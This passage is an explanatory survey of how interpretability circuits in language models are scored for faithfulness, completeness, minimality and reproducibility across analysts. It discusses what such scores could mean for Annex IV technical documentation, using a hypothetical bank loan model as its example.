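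GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and picked out 26 of them. Some detect the repeated name, others steer later heads away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

To check that these heads perform the task, the researchers ablated all the others and ran the model. Setting the ablated heads to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a head's usual level of activity. So they set each ablated head to its average activity over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". No name repeats in these sentences, so the averages preserve the grammar but remove the information the task requires.

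The experiment measured how well the 26 heads perform with much of the network still contributing. The other heads supplied their average activity, and the researchers left the MLP layers, which process each position separately, intact. When they ablated all the MLP layers except the first, the model could no longer do the task. A provider that wrote in its Annex IV file that "these 26 heads perform the task" would therefore be overstating the result.

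### Faithful but incomplete

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the network's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Write F(M) for the whole model's average logit difference and F(C) for the average when only circuit C is working normally. A circuit is faithful if these are close:

Faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

A circuit is complete if it contains every part the model uses for the behaviour. (The attribution axiom called completeness, under which importances must add up to the change in output, is a different idea.) To test this, the analyst chooses a subset K of the circuit's parts, ablates it in both the circuit and the whole model, and compares them again:

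Incompleteness = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

C \ K means the circuit without the parts in K. The score should be small for every K, because removing K should affect a circuit that includes everything relevant in the same way it affects the model.

Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either is enough to produce a logit difference of 4. Without both, the difference is 0. An analyst who finds only C₁ will measure F(C₁) = 4 and F(M) = 4, so the faithfulness gap is 0, the best possible score. But if K is the whole of C₁, removing K from the analyst's circuit leaves nothing, and its score drops to 0. Removing K from the model leaves C₂, which still produces 4, so the incompleteness is 4, the worst possible score.

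This would matter a great deal to a regulator. Suppose the bank's network detects an applicant's district from her postcode and also from the branch where she applied. The provider documents only the postcode circuit, which is perfectly faithful, and the regulator orders the provider to disable it. The bank will still refuse loans to applicants from the district, because the branch circuit has the same effect.

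Real networks have backup components too. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They suspect the backups come from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so that it learns to work without them.

### Minimality

The whole network is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit, but it explains nothing. Minimality is the requirement that every part of a circuit is needed. For each part v, the analyst looks for a subset K of the circuit's other parts that makes the following score large:

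Minimality = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

This is the effect of removing v once the parts in K are gone. In the example with two identical circuits, removing one part of C₁ from the combined circuit changes nothing, because C₂ still works. If the analyst removes C₂ first, removing an essential part of C₁ lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, which shows that the part contributes.

A complete circuit must pass the completeness test for every K, but a part counts as necessary if the analyst finds a single K that shows its effect. If the search for K isn't thorough, the circuit will therefore look more complete and less minimal than it is.

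### How the indirect-object circuit scored

The whole model had an average logit difference of 3.56, and the faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, although some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and some heads that push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, or about 3% of the model's performance, compared with 13% for the fuller circuit. If a regulator allowed a gap of up to 10%, the simpler circuit would pass and the fuller one would fail, even though the fuller one contains more of what the model uses.

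The fuller circuit did much better than the simpler one on the first completeness tests. Its incompleteness was low when the researchers ablated ten random subsets of its heads, and when they ablated each class of heads, such as all the name movers. The researchers then used a greedy search, which builds K one head at a time to make the incompleteness as large as possible. It found subsets for which the fuller circuit's incompleteness was as high as 3.09, or 87% of the original 3.56. The simpler circuit did about equally badly.

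The definition requires the circuit to match the model for every subset, including these, and the researchers concluded that their circuit failed the hardest tests. These subsets are arguably unfair, because they usually mixed heads from several classes in ways the researchers could not interpret. A network missing such an odd collection of parts may behave erratically, much as an image model does when half the pixels are black.

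Nobody can realistically check every subset. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million. At one second per check, testing them all would take just over two years, and a circuit with 40 parts would take about 35,000 years. Random samples don't help much. If a share p of all subsets would fail, the chance that ten random subsets all pass is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.26. Ten passes therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that no more than about 26% of subsets fail, so about 17 million could still fail.

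A failing result is much stronger evidence than a passing one, because anyone with access to the model can ablate the same parts and check it. A passing result means only that the tester has not found a failure, so its strength as evidence depends on how thoroughly the tester searched.

### Checking what the parts do

These scores test which parts are included in a circuit, but not whether the descriptions of those parts are correct. If someone swapped the labels on a circuit diagram, so that the name movers were labelled as detecting repeated names, none of the scores would change. Yet point 2(b) of Annex IV requires an account of a system's general logic, and that account needs the labels.

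Causal scrubbing (Lawrence Chan and colleagues, 2022) tests the description as well. The analyst states what each part supposedly computes, then replaces a part's activity with its activity on another input where, according to the description, it should compute the same thing. If many such replacements leave the model's behaviour intact, the description has passed a demanding test. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls causal scrubbing an early principled approach to evaluating interpretations.

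Wang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment of this kind. They believed that certain heads signal the position of the repeated name to later heads, not the name itself. When they replaced these heads' activity with activity from sentences where the position was different, the drop in performance was at least 88% of the drop from disrupting the later heads directly. When they changed the names but kept the positions, it was less than 8%. This supports their description of those heads, but a full test would need an equally precise claim about every part of the circuit, and they acknowledge that they don't understand several parts.

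### Tests that a circuit can pass or fail

Wang and colleagues reported how large the gaps were and left readers to judge whether they were acceptable. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced statistical tests that a circuit either passes or fails, which is closer to what a legal threshold requires.

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the whole model on each input. If the two perform equally well, each should do better on about half the inputs. The circuit fails if the share of inputs on which it does better is significantly outside 40% to 60%. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's performance is related to the original model's. If the circuit alone accounted for the model's performance, there should be no relation. The minimality test removes one connection at a time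 and compares the effect with that of removing randomly added connections.

They tested six circuits. Two came from small networks that other researchers had compiled from computer programs, so the correct circuits were known in advance. The other four came from trained networks. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, the docstring circuit fills in variable names in a program's documentation, and the greater-than circuit completes "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The fourth was the indirect-object circuit.

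| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits are known to be right, and they passed every test, which gives some confidence in the tests. The results for trained networks are less encouraging. The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test, and the induction and docstring circuits came from toy networks. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

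The four trained circuits were still far from arbitrary. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Random circuits are a useful control, but a circuit can be more faithful than they are and still omit something important.

The minimality result seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that every head in the indirect-object circuit mattered. But Wang and colleagues tested heads rather than connections, and they could ablate the backups before testing a part. Shi and colleagues remove each connection while the rest of the circuit still works. In the example with two identical circuits, every connection in the complete circuit would count as unnecessary under this stricter test, because the other copy would always take over. If a law required both completeness and this kind of minimality,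 a provider whose model had full backups could not comply.

A weakness of the equivalence test is that it counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every input would fail, while one that scored 5 points too high on half the inputs and 5 points too low on the rest would pass.

The equivalence and independence tests are also easier to pass with less data. Both start from the assumption that the circuit is good, so it passes unless there is enough evidence against it. Suppose a circuit does better than the model on 70% of inputs, so it should fail the equivalence test. With ten test inputs and the usual 5% significance level, it would fail only if it did better on at least nine, so it would pass about 85% of the time. With 1,000 inputs, it would almost always fail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study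 how often their tests miss bad circuits. A legal version would need to set a minimum sample size or require the company to prove equivalence.

### Scores across many circuit sizes

Analysts usually rank a network's connections by importance and keep those above a cut-off, so a circuit's score depends partly on where they put the cut-off. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a public benchmark, avoid this by testing circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. For each size, they calculate faithfulness as a fraction:

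f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is a logit difference and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated model gets 0, and one that matches the whole model gets 1. If k is the share of connections in the circuit, the benchmark's two scores are:

CPR = area under f, as k goes from 0 to 1

CMD = area between f and 1, as k goes from 0 to 1

A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the best circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0. Suppose f is 0 with no connections, 1.0 with 10% of them, 1.4 with 50% and 1.0 with all of them. Joining these points with straight lines gives a CPR of 1.13 and a CMD of 0.23. A method whose circuits matched the model exactly at every size would get a CMD of 0 but a CPR of only 1. The first method gets the higher CPR because its middle-sized circuit leaves out parts that reduce the model's performance.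 If a model refused someone a loan, such a circuit might show everything that counted against the applicant but leave out everything in her favour. CMD is therefore the better choice for a law about what a model does.

The benchmark's four tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing simple arithmetic, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions. Its largest model, Llama-3.1 8B, has 8 billion parameters. Random circuits had CMDs of around 0.7. The best methods achieved 0.01 on the indirect-object task with Llama, and 0.18 on the harder science questions.

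A CMD of 0.01 does not show that a method works well for circuits small enough to read, because half of the score comes from circuits with more than half of the model's connections, which nobody could read. If a method recovered nothing until its circuits had 1% of the connections and everything once they had 2%, its CMD would still be only 0.015. In a large network, even 1% of the connections may be far too many for a person to follow.

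Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit and measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others. The best method scored 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random guessing gives about 0.5. The method with the best CMD for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task (0.02) scored only 0.28. It ablates every connection individually, which is so slow that the researchers gave it fewer examples, and this may partly explain its low score. Even so, a method that finds faithful circuits in one model may not find the right circuit in another.

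The benchmark helps researchers choose between methods, but it wasn't designed to judge a single circuit. Mueller and colleagues describe their minimality measure as mainly a relative comparison and note that the best and worst possible scores for a real network are hard to predict. A regulator would have the same difficulty as with deletion scores, where the best achievable result differs between models.

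### A cheaper completeness test

Some researchers test completeness by removing the whole circuit from the model and measuring the damage:

Removal damage = D(M \ C, M)

D measures how much two sets of outputs differ, and a larger difference is better. The test needs one ablation instead of 67 million. It also works on the example with two identical circuits, because removing C₁ doesn't change the outputs while C₂ remains, which shows that C₁ is incomplete.

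Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, analysed what this test can detect by treating a network as a combination of three kinds of gate. At an AND gate, a part responds only if all its inputs are on. At an OR gate, one input is enough. At an ADDER gate, the contributions add up. With two inputs, the gates behave like this:

| Gate | Both inputs on | One input off | Both inputs off |
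|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Most methods for finding circuits start with the working model and switch off one connection at a time, moving from the first column of numbers to the second. This reveals the inputs to AND and ADDER gates but not to OR gates, where switching off one input has no effect. The opposite approach starts with everything off and restores one connection at a time, moving from the third column to the second. It reveals the inputs to OR and ADDER gates but not to AND gates.

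The same table shows what each score misses. A circuit needs only one input from each OR gate to be faithful, so it can score high on faithfulness without including the backups. The removal test has the opposite weakness, because removing one input is enough to break an AND gate. Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant only when it detects both high debts and a short time at her address. A circuit with only the debt input would get full marks on the removal test, since removing that input would stop the refusals, but it would leave out one of the two reasons for them.

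In this simplified picture, a circuit that gets perfect scores for both faithfulness and removal damage must contain every input to every gate, which is a good reason to use the two tests together. But real circuits rarely get perfect scores, and removal damage also rises with circuit size, so a regulator would have to limit size too.

Chen and colleagues combined both search directions and tested the result on GPT-2 small with three tasks: indirect-object, greater-than and grammatical agreement. They compared circuits with equal numbers of connections, from 100 to 5,000. Removing the circuits found by the combined search damaged the model noticeably more than removing the standard ones, so the standard circuits were incomplete. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so checking faithfulness alone would not have revealed this.

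The gates also seemed to reflect real structure in the network. On the indirect-object task, OR gates almost always joined parts that did the same job, as expected of backups, while AND gates usually joined parts with different jobs.

### Scores for attribution graphs

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, train a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using millions of "features", many of which match an idea that a person can recognise. For a single prompt, they then draw an attribution graph, which traces how the input words activate features, how these activate other features, and how the last ones produce the next word. Error nodes in the graph represent any activity that the features don't account for.

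Two scores measure how much of the graph runs through features rather than error nodes. *Circuit Tracing* introduced them, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them concisely. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or input words rather than error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. Replacement is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input words without passing through an error node.

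Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from features or words and 20% from errors. Completeness is then 0.80 however long the paths are. The replacement score falls with every step, to 0.8² = 0.64 after two steps and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 after four. Ameisen and colleagues report that on one example prompt their main method scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A simpler method, which imitates each layer separately, scored almost the same for completeness (0.78) but only 0.37 for replacement. The simpler method tends to produce longer paths, which averaged 3.7 steps on another prompt, compared with 2.3 for the main method.

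This kind of completeness has little in common with the kind Wang and colleagues measured. It involves no ablation, and the graphs normally show only features that are active on the prompt. A backup that becomes active only when something else fails would not appear in the graph, and its absence would not lower the score.

Full graphs can have millions of connections even for short prompts, so researchers prune them before reading them. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report the cost:

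| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

If a regulator required a completeness of 0.8, the default graph would fail, and the company would have to submit one with more than twice as many nodes. An expert might manage to read 137 nodes for one decision, but a loan officer could not.

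Both scores describe the imitation, which may not work in the same way as the model. In an 18-layer research model, the imitation alone chose the same next word as the original on about half of a set of fairly difficult prompts. For each graph, the researchers add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but they stress that this doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, so they also ran ablation experiments. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later but got much worse over many layers.

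Other results also suggest that a better imitation doesn't always get a better score. Researchers from five organisations repeated and extended this work in a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. In one of their experiments on GPT-2, extra training brought the imitation's outputs closer to the original model's, reducing a standard measure of the difference from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* scored graphs for 300 conversations, and the method with the highest scores was slightly worse than another method at reconstructing the model's activity.

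A graph can also omit the most important step without lowering its scores. The method takes as given which earlier words each attention head attends to, and explains only what happens next. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of features that respond to the text after "(B)", but it didn't show how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct. This gap doesn't create error nodes, so it affects neither score. The researchers found that this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. A team at Fudan University has since extended the method to attention, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

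The scores also count a feature as explained whether or not anyone understands it. Even in simple addition, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes mislabelled features when they looked only at examples of text that activated those features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a stricter version of the scores from the website Neuronpedia, which counts only features the analyst has placed in a group. This is closer to what a reader needs, but two companies could both report "completeness" while measuring different things. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores as a guide for improving their methods and for spotting prompts the methods handle badly, not as quantities to optimise.

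### How much of a model the scores cover

Since 2022, researchers have scored circuits in much larger models, but still for narrow behaviours. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, free software for attribution graphs that works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools. Claude 3.5 Haiku may be larger, but Anthropic has not published its size.

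| Work | Largest model | Behaviour covered |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) | One kind of sentence, from 15 templates |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Six circuits, each for one task |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Three tasks |
| Mueller and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B | Four tasks |
| Hanna and colleagues | Models with up to 14 billion parameters | The next word after one prompt |
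| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size unpublished) | The next word after one prompt |

The larger models in the table are explained with attribution graphs, which are narrower than task circuits. A graph covers one output, while a circuit covers many inputs, as an Annex IV description must. Lindsey and colleagues compare the graphs to execution traces, which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. A graph could therefore be relevant to one refused applicant under the GDPR or Article 86, but a provider would have to combine many graphs to describe its system.

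Long documents are a further obstacle. Hanna and colleagues note that the number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the input. The table of connections between features grows with the square of the number of features, so a loan file ten times as long needs a table about a hundred times as large. If the model writes a page of reasoning before it decides, each word of that page has its own graph.

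Even a well-studied task can have inputs that its circuit doesn't explain. Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of the indirect-object circuit to guess that GPT-2 small would struggle if both names appeared twice. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence instead repeated John, the name already used twice, the rate was only 0.4%. This is good evidence that the circuit taught them something about the model, although they concede that someone could have found such examples without it. They also don't fully understand how the network processes these sentences, which weren't in the set they used to score the circuit. A circuit for a bank's model might similarly score well on ordinary applications but explain little about unusual ones.

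*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying a model's general behaviour. Its method estimates which part of a given size best reproduces the full network's output, rather than its score on one chosen task. In various language models, a small part of the network, mostly in the early layers, could reconstruct the model's probabilities for the most likely next words. This indicates how much of the network is needed to produce an output, but not what the parts do.

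No score in the table estimates what share of a model's behaviour its known circuits explain. To calculate that share, researchers would need a list of everything the model can do, and nobody has such a list for a general-purpose language model. A regulator could at most name particular behaviours, such as how the bank's model uses a postcode, and require a circuit for each.

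## Whether two analysts reach the same circuit

If a regulator required the bank to file a circuit showing how its model uses a postcode, an inspector might check the filing by looking for the circuit herself. She and the bank's analyst would each make many small choices. If reasonable choices lead to different circuits, the filing depends on who did the work, and the inspector can't tell a mistake from an ordinary difference of method. Researchers have already had this problem. Mahale cites an account by Lan and colleagues of two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third that found both partly correct and impossible to compare.

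### Six choices behind one faithfulness score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that define an ablation. An analyst chooses how finely to divide the network, for instance into layers, heads or neurons, and whether to ablate whole parts, single connections between parts, or complete paths from input to output. She also chooses the replacement value and whether to ablate at every word or only at certain positions. She can remove information from a normal input or restore it to an altered one, and she can ablate either the circuit or everything outside it. In principle, the options they list allow 384 combinations. They compared seven published studies and found that no two had used the same combination.

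They then tried other reasonable combinations on the indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%. The score is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the whole model's. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, while ablating at every word position lowered it. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so ablating individual connections at those positions tests their claim most closely. The median score on that test was well over 100%.

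A circuit's score also depends on whether the analyst averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. The second method also gave much higher scores on the real circuit.

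Scores for single sentences varied even more, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute such extremes mostly to the score's denominator, the model's logit difference. If the model barely prefers one name over the other, with a logit difference of 0.01, a circuit with a difference of 1 scores 10,000%, even though the two differences are only 0.99 apart.

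The choice of ablation matters more, because it partly determines what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny network, compiled from a program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about each character's position. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. But replacing its activity with activity from another text changes nothing, because positions are the same in every text, so under that test the connection doesn't count. Earlier researchers had tested three search methods on networks like this and concluded that none fully found the correct circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to search for the circuit and to define the correct one, all three methods found it perfectly.

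At the bank, an analyst who replaces activity with values from other loan applications will leave out the components that detect that the document is a loan application, because they do the same thing for every applicant. They will be included if the analyst replaces it with zeros instead. Neither analyst is wrong, so a regulator could prescribe one method only after deciding which of the two circuits an auditor needs.

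### Rerunning the search on new data

An analyst using the same method may get a different circuit from different data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. Most automated methods rank connections by their average importance over many inputs. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact importance across inputs was about half the mean. With a popular fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging reduces this noise, but a small change in the average can still move a borderline connection into or out of the circuit.

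To measure the effect, they created 100 datasets by picking examples from the original at random with replacement (bootstrapping), so that some examples appeared more than once and others not at all. They reran the whole search on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It ranges from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical circuits. The overlap averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs. Results varied more for two Llama models with about 1 billion parameters than for GPT-2 small, which is discouraging because a language model in regulated use would probably be larger still.

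Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. The same methods nearly reached 0.8 with freshly generated datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799) but fell far short with bootstrapping. This is odd, because a fresh dataset should differ from the original at least as much as a resampled one does. A legal rule would have to specify how the data are resampled as well as the minimum overlap, and it would test only repeatability, not reproducibility.

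Changing the settings had larger effects. The researchers tried seven configurations on the Llama model trained to follow instructions and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. On the greater-than task, one configuration's circuit had 10 connections and the typical circuit had 28, but they shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. Both still matched the model's answers on about 80% of inputs. On the indirect-object task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or one shared connection out of 14, but those two circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs and would have been too inaccurate to file.

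### Several right answers, and answers from random networks

Some of this instability is noise, which more data or better methods could reduce. Non-identifiability is a different problem: several incompatible explanations fit a model equally well, and no amount of data can single one out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for it in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and gave a positive output when exactly one of its two inputs was on. They found 85 circuits that did this perfectly. Each circuit had on average about 536 valid interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of one simple behaviour.

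Suppose a bank's network flags a joint application when exactly one partner has signed it. The network might check whether anyone has signed and then rule out applications that both have signed, or it might check separately for "only the first partner" and "only the second". Both explanations predict every output correctly. An applicant who wants to know what to change can use either one, and Méloux and colleagues accept that a practical standard of this kind might be enough. But an engineer whom a regulator has ordered to disable one of the steps needs to know which steps exist. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, because several explanations were equally simple in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

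These were toy networks. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, so real models may be less ambiguous. But the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

Analysts can also agree on an explanation of something that isn't there. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from research on AI models. Several kinds of method, including circuit searches, have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Two analysts who ran the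 same flawed search on such a network might find exactly the same circuit.

The first remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to repeat the analysis on a copy of the model with randomised weights and discount any finding that is about as strong there. This takes few resources, and a regulator could easily require it. The paper calls it a low bar, though, because a circuit can pass and still be only one of many that fit the trained model equally well.

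### How often the filed statement would change

Mahale measured how often differences between circuits would change what a provider writes in its Annex IV file. The study simulated analysts who examined the same model, GPT-2 small, with the same software but chose different defensible settings. The behaviour they studied was identifying the indirect object of a sentence.

The settings covered seven choices, and every option came from a published implementation. There were seven search methods, 22 combinations of ablation method and altered sentences, four metrics for scoring a circuit, three thresholds, two prompt wordings, and five random seeds for sampling the prompts. Together these make 18,480 specifications, each a complete set of choices that an analyst might make. Mahale pre-registered the study by publishing the plan and the criteria for each result before running it, and also drafted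 an abstract for each outcome.

One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, so the results come from the remaining 7,561, slightly less than half.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a structured statement of the kind a provider might file. Mahale did not use a language model for this step, because differences in its wording would have been hard to separate from differences between the circuits. In the main version, the statement names the layers that contribute most and classifies the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed by its number of parts.

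| Statement | Share of specifications |
|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 41.1% |
| Late layers, sparse | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderate | 8.7% |
| Late layers, distributed | 6.5% |
| Early layers, sparse | 6.3% |
| Four other statements | 9.0% |

The two most common statements contradict each other about where in the network the computation happens. Two randomly chosen specifications had a 73.2% chance of producing different statements (the flip rate). The median overlap between circuits was 0.04, and only 1% of pairs exceeded the minimum of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues suggest. Mahale also tested statements meant for the person affected by a decision. Even the coarsest, which had only two possible forms, differed for 39.5% of pairs.

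A regulator might hope to solve the problem by prescribing the most important setting, but no single setting was enough:

| What stays fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The ablation method and the choice of altered sentences together explained most of the variation in the circuits' size. A regulator who looked only at the circuits might therefore prescribe the ablation method, but doing so would hardly make the statements more consistent. Fixing the seed made almost no difference, so coarse statements may stay the same despite much of the resampling noise that affects individual connections.

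The overlap is very low partly because the circuits differ so much in size. A third of the surviving circuits had 10 connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000, which is nearly a third of the whole network. A circuit of 10 connections can't have an overlap above 0.001 with a circuit of 10,000, even if the larger one contains all of it. For analysts who agreed beforehand how large a circuit to file, 27.1% is probably the fairer figure. They would still disagree more than a quarter of the time about which layers perform the computation. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 38.2%, so the real circuits contain some information about the model.

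The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale had planned to repeat it on Pythia-160m, a small model of a different design, but had not done so when the study appeared on 12 August 2026. Because of the discarded specifications, one metric, comprehensiveness, accounts for 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%. Real analysts also don't choose their settings at random. If most of them followed the same tutorial, they would agree more often than these figures suggest, without being any more likely to be right.

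### The filability rule

Mahale also proposes a rule for deciding when evidence from a circuit is consistent enough to file. The provider lists the settings that a competent analyst could defend, runs them all, and works out the share p of specifications that produce each statement. With many specifications:

Flip rate = 1 − Σ p²

Filable at tolerance α if the largest p ≥ 1 − α

Suppose the specifications for the bank's model produce three statements, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The chance that two specifications produce the same statement is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so the flip rate is 62%. At a tolerance of 20%, the most common statement needs a share of at least 80%. It has only 50%, so the bank can't file it. The most common statement about GPT-2 small has a share of 41.1%, which fails at every tolerance Mahale considered (5%, 10% and 20%).

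A tolerance of 20% can let two analysts disagree more than 20% of the time. If one statement has a share of exactly 80% and another has the remaining 20%, two analysts who choose at random will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. To keep disagreement to 5%, the regulator would have to require a share of about 97.5%.

The rule is attractive mainly because the regulator doesn't have to decide which setting is correct. But the result depends on the provider's list, which the provider could shorten to suit itself, and every setting on the list counts equally even if hardly anyone would use it. Vague statements also pass easily. The statement "the model uses several of its layers" would probably get a share of 100% but give the regulator no useful information. Even a precise statement could pass and still be wrong if every setting on the list had the same flaw.

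### Different circuits, perhaps one mechanism

Two circuits with few connections in common may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model saw a sequence of several words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and had to supply the next word. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, and found 75 circuits in all.

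The circuits looked quite different from one another. Even circuits for equally common words had an average overlap of 0.795 in the smallest model and only 0.385 in the largest. But these differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. Adding connections found only in one word group's circuit to the shared connections helped with the other groups 81% to 97% as much as with that group. In the four larger models, the connections most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

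To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one rule after one cue and another rule after a different cue, and the tests detected it. They also found that a common, looser way of testing circuits can hide such patterns. This method keeps every outgoing connection from each selected part, instead of only the selected connections, which raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

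Mahale anticipated the objection and tested it with their measures. If the circuits in the Annex IV study were interchangeable, they should get the same examples right and wrong. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of examples, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

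These results only partly show whether two analysts would reach the same circuit. The least accurate circuits got about 51% of examples right, about what guessing between the two names would achieve, so their disagreements are weak evidence about whether good circuits share a mechanism. Kappa was also below 0.05 for circuits that were right about 95% of the time, but two such circuits could share the main mechanism and fail on different sentences.

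Both studies could be right, because Mahale changed the method, while Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the inputs. Their work suggests that analysts could improve their results by repeating the search and reporting only the connections that appear in most runs. But this wouldn't resolve a disagreement about layers. If one analyst attributes a behaviour to early layers and another attributes it to late layers, the regulator still has two incompatible filings, even if both circuits are fragments of the same mechanism.

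### Search methods that vary less

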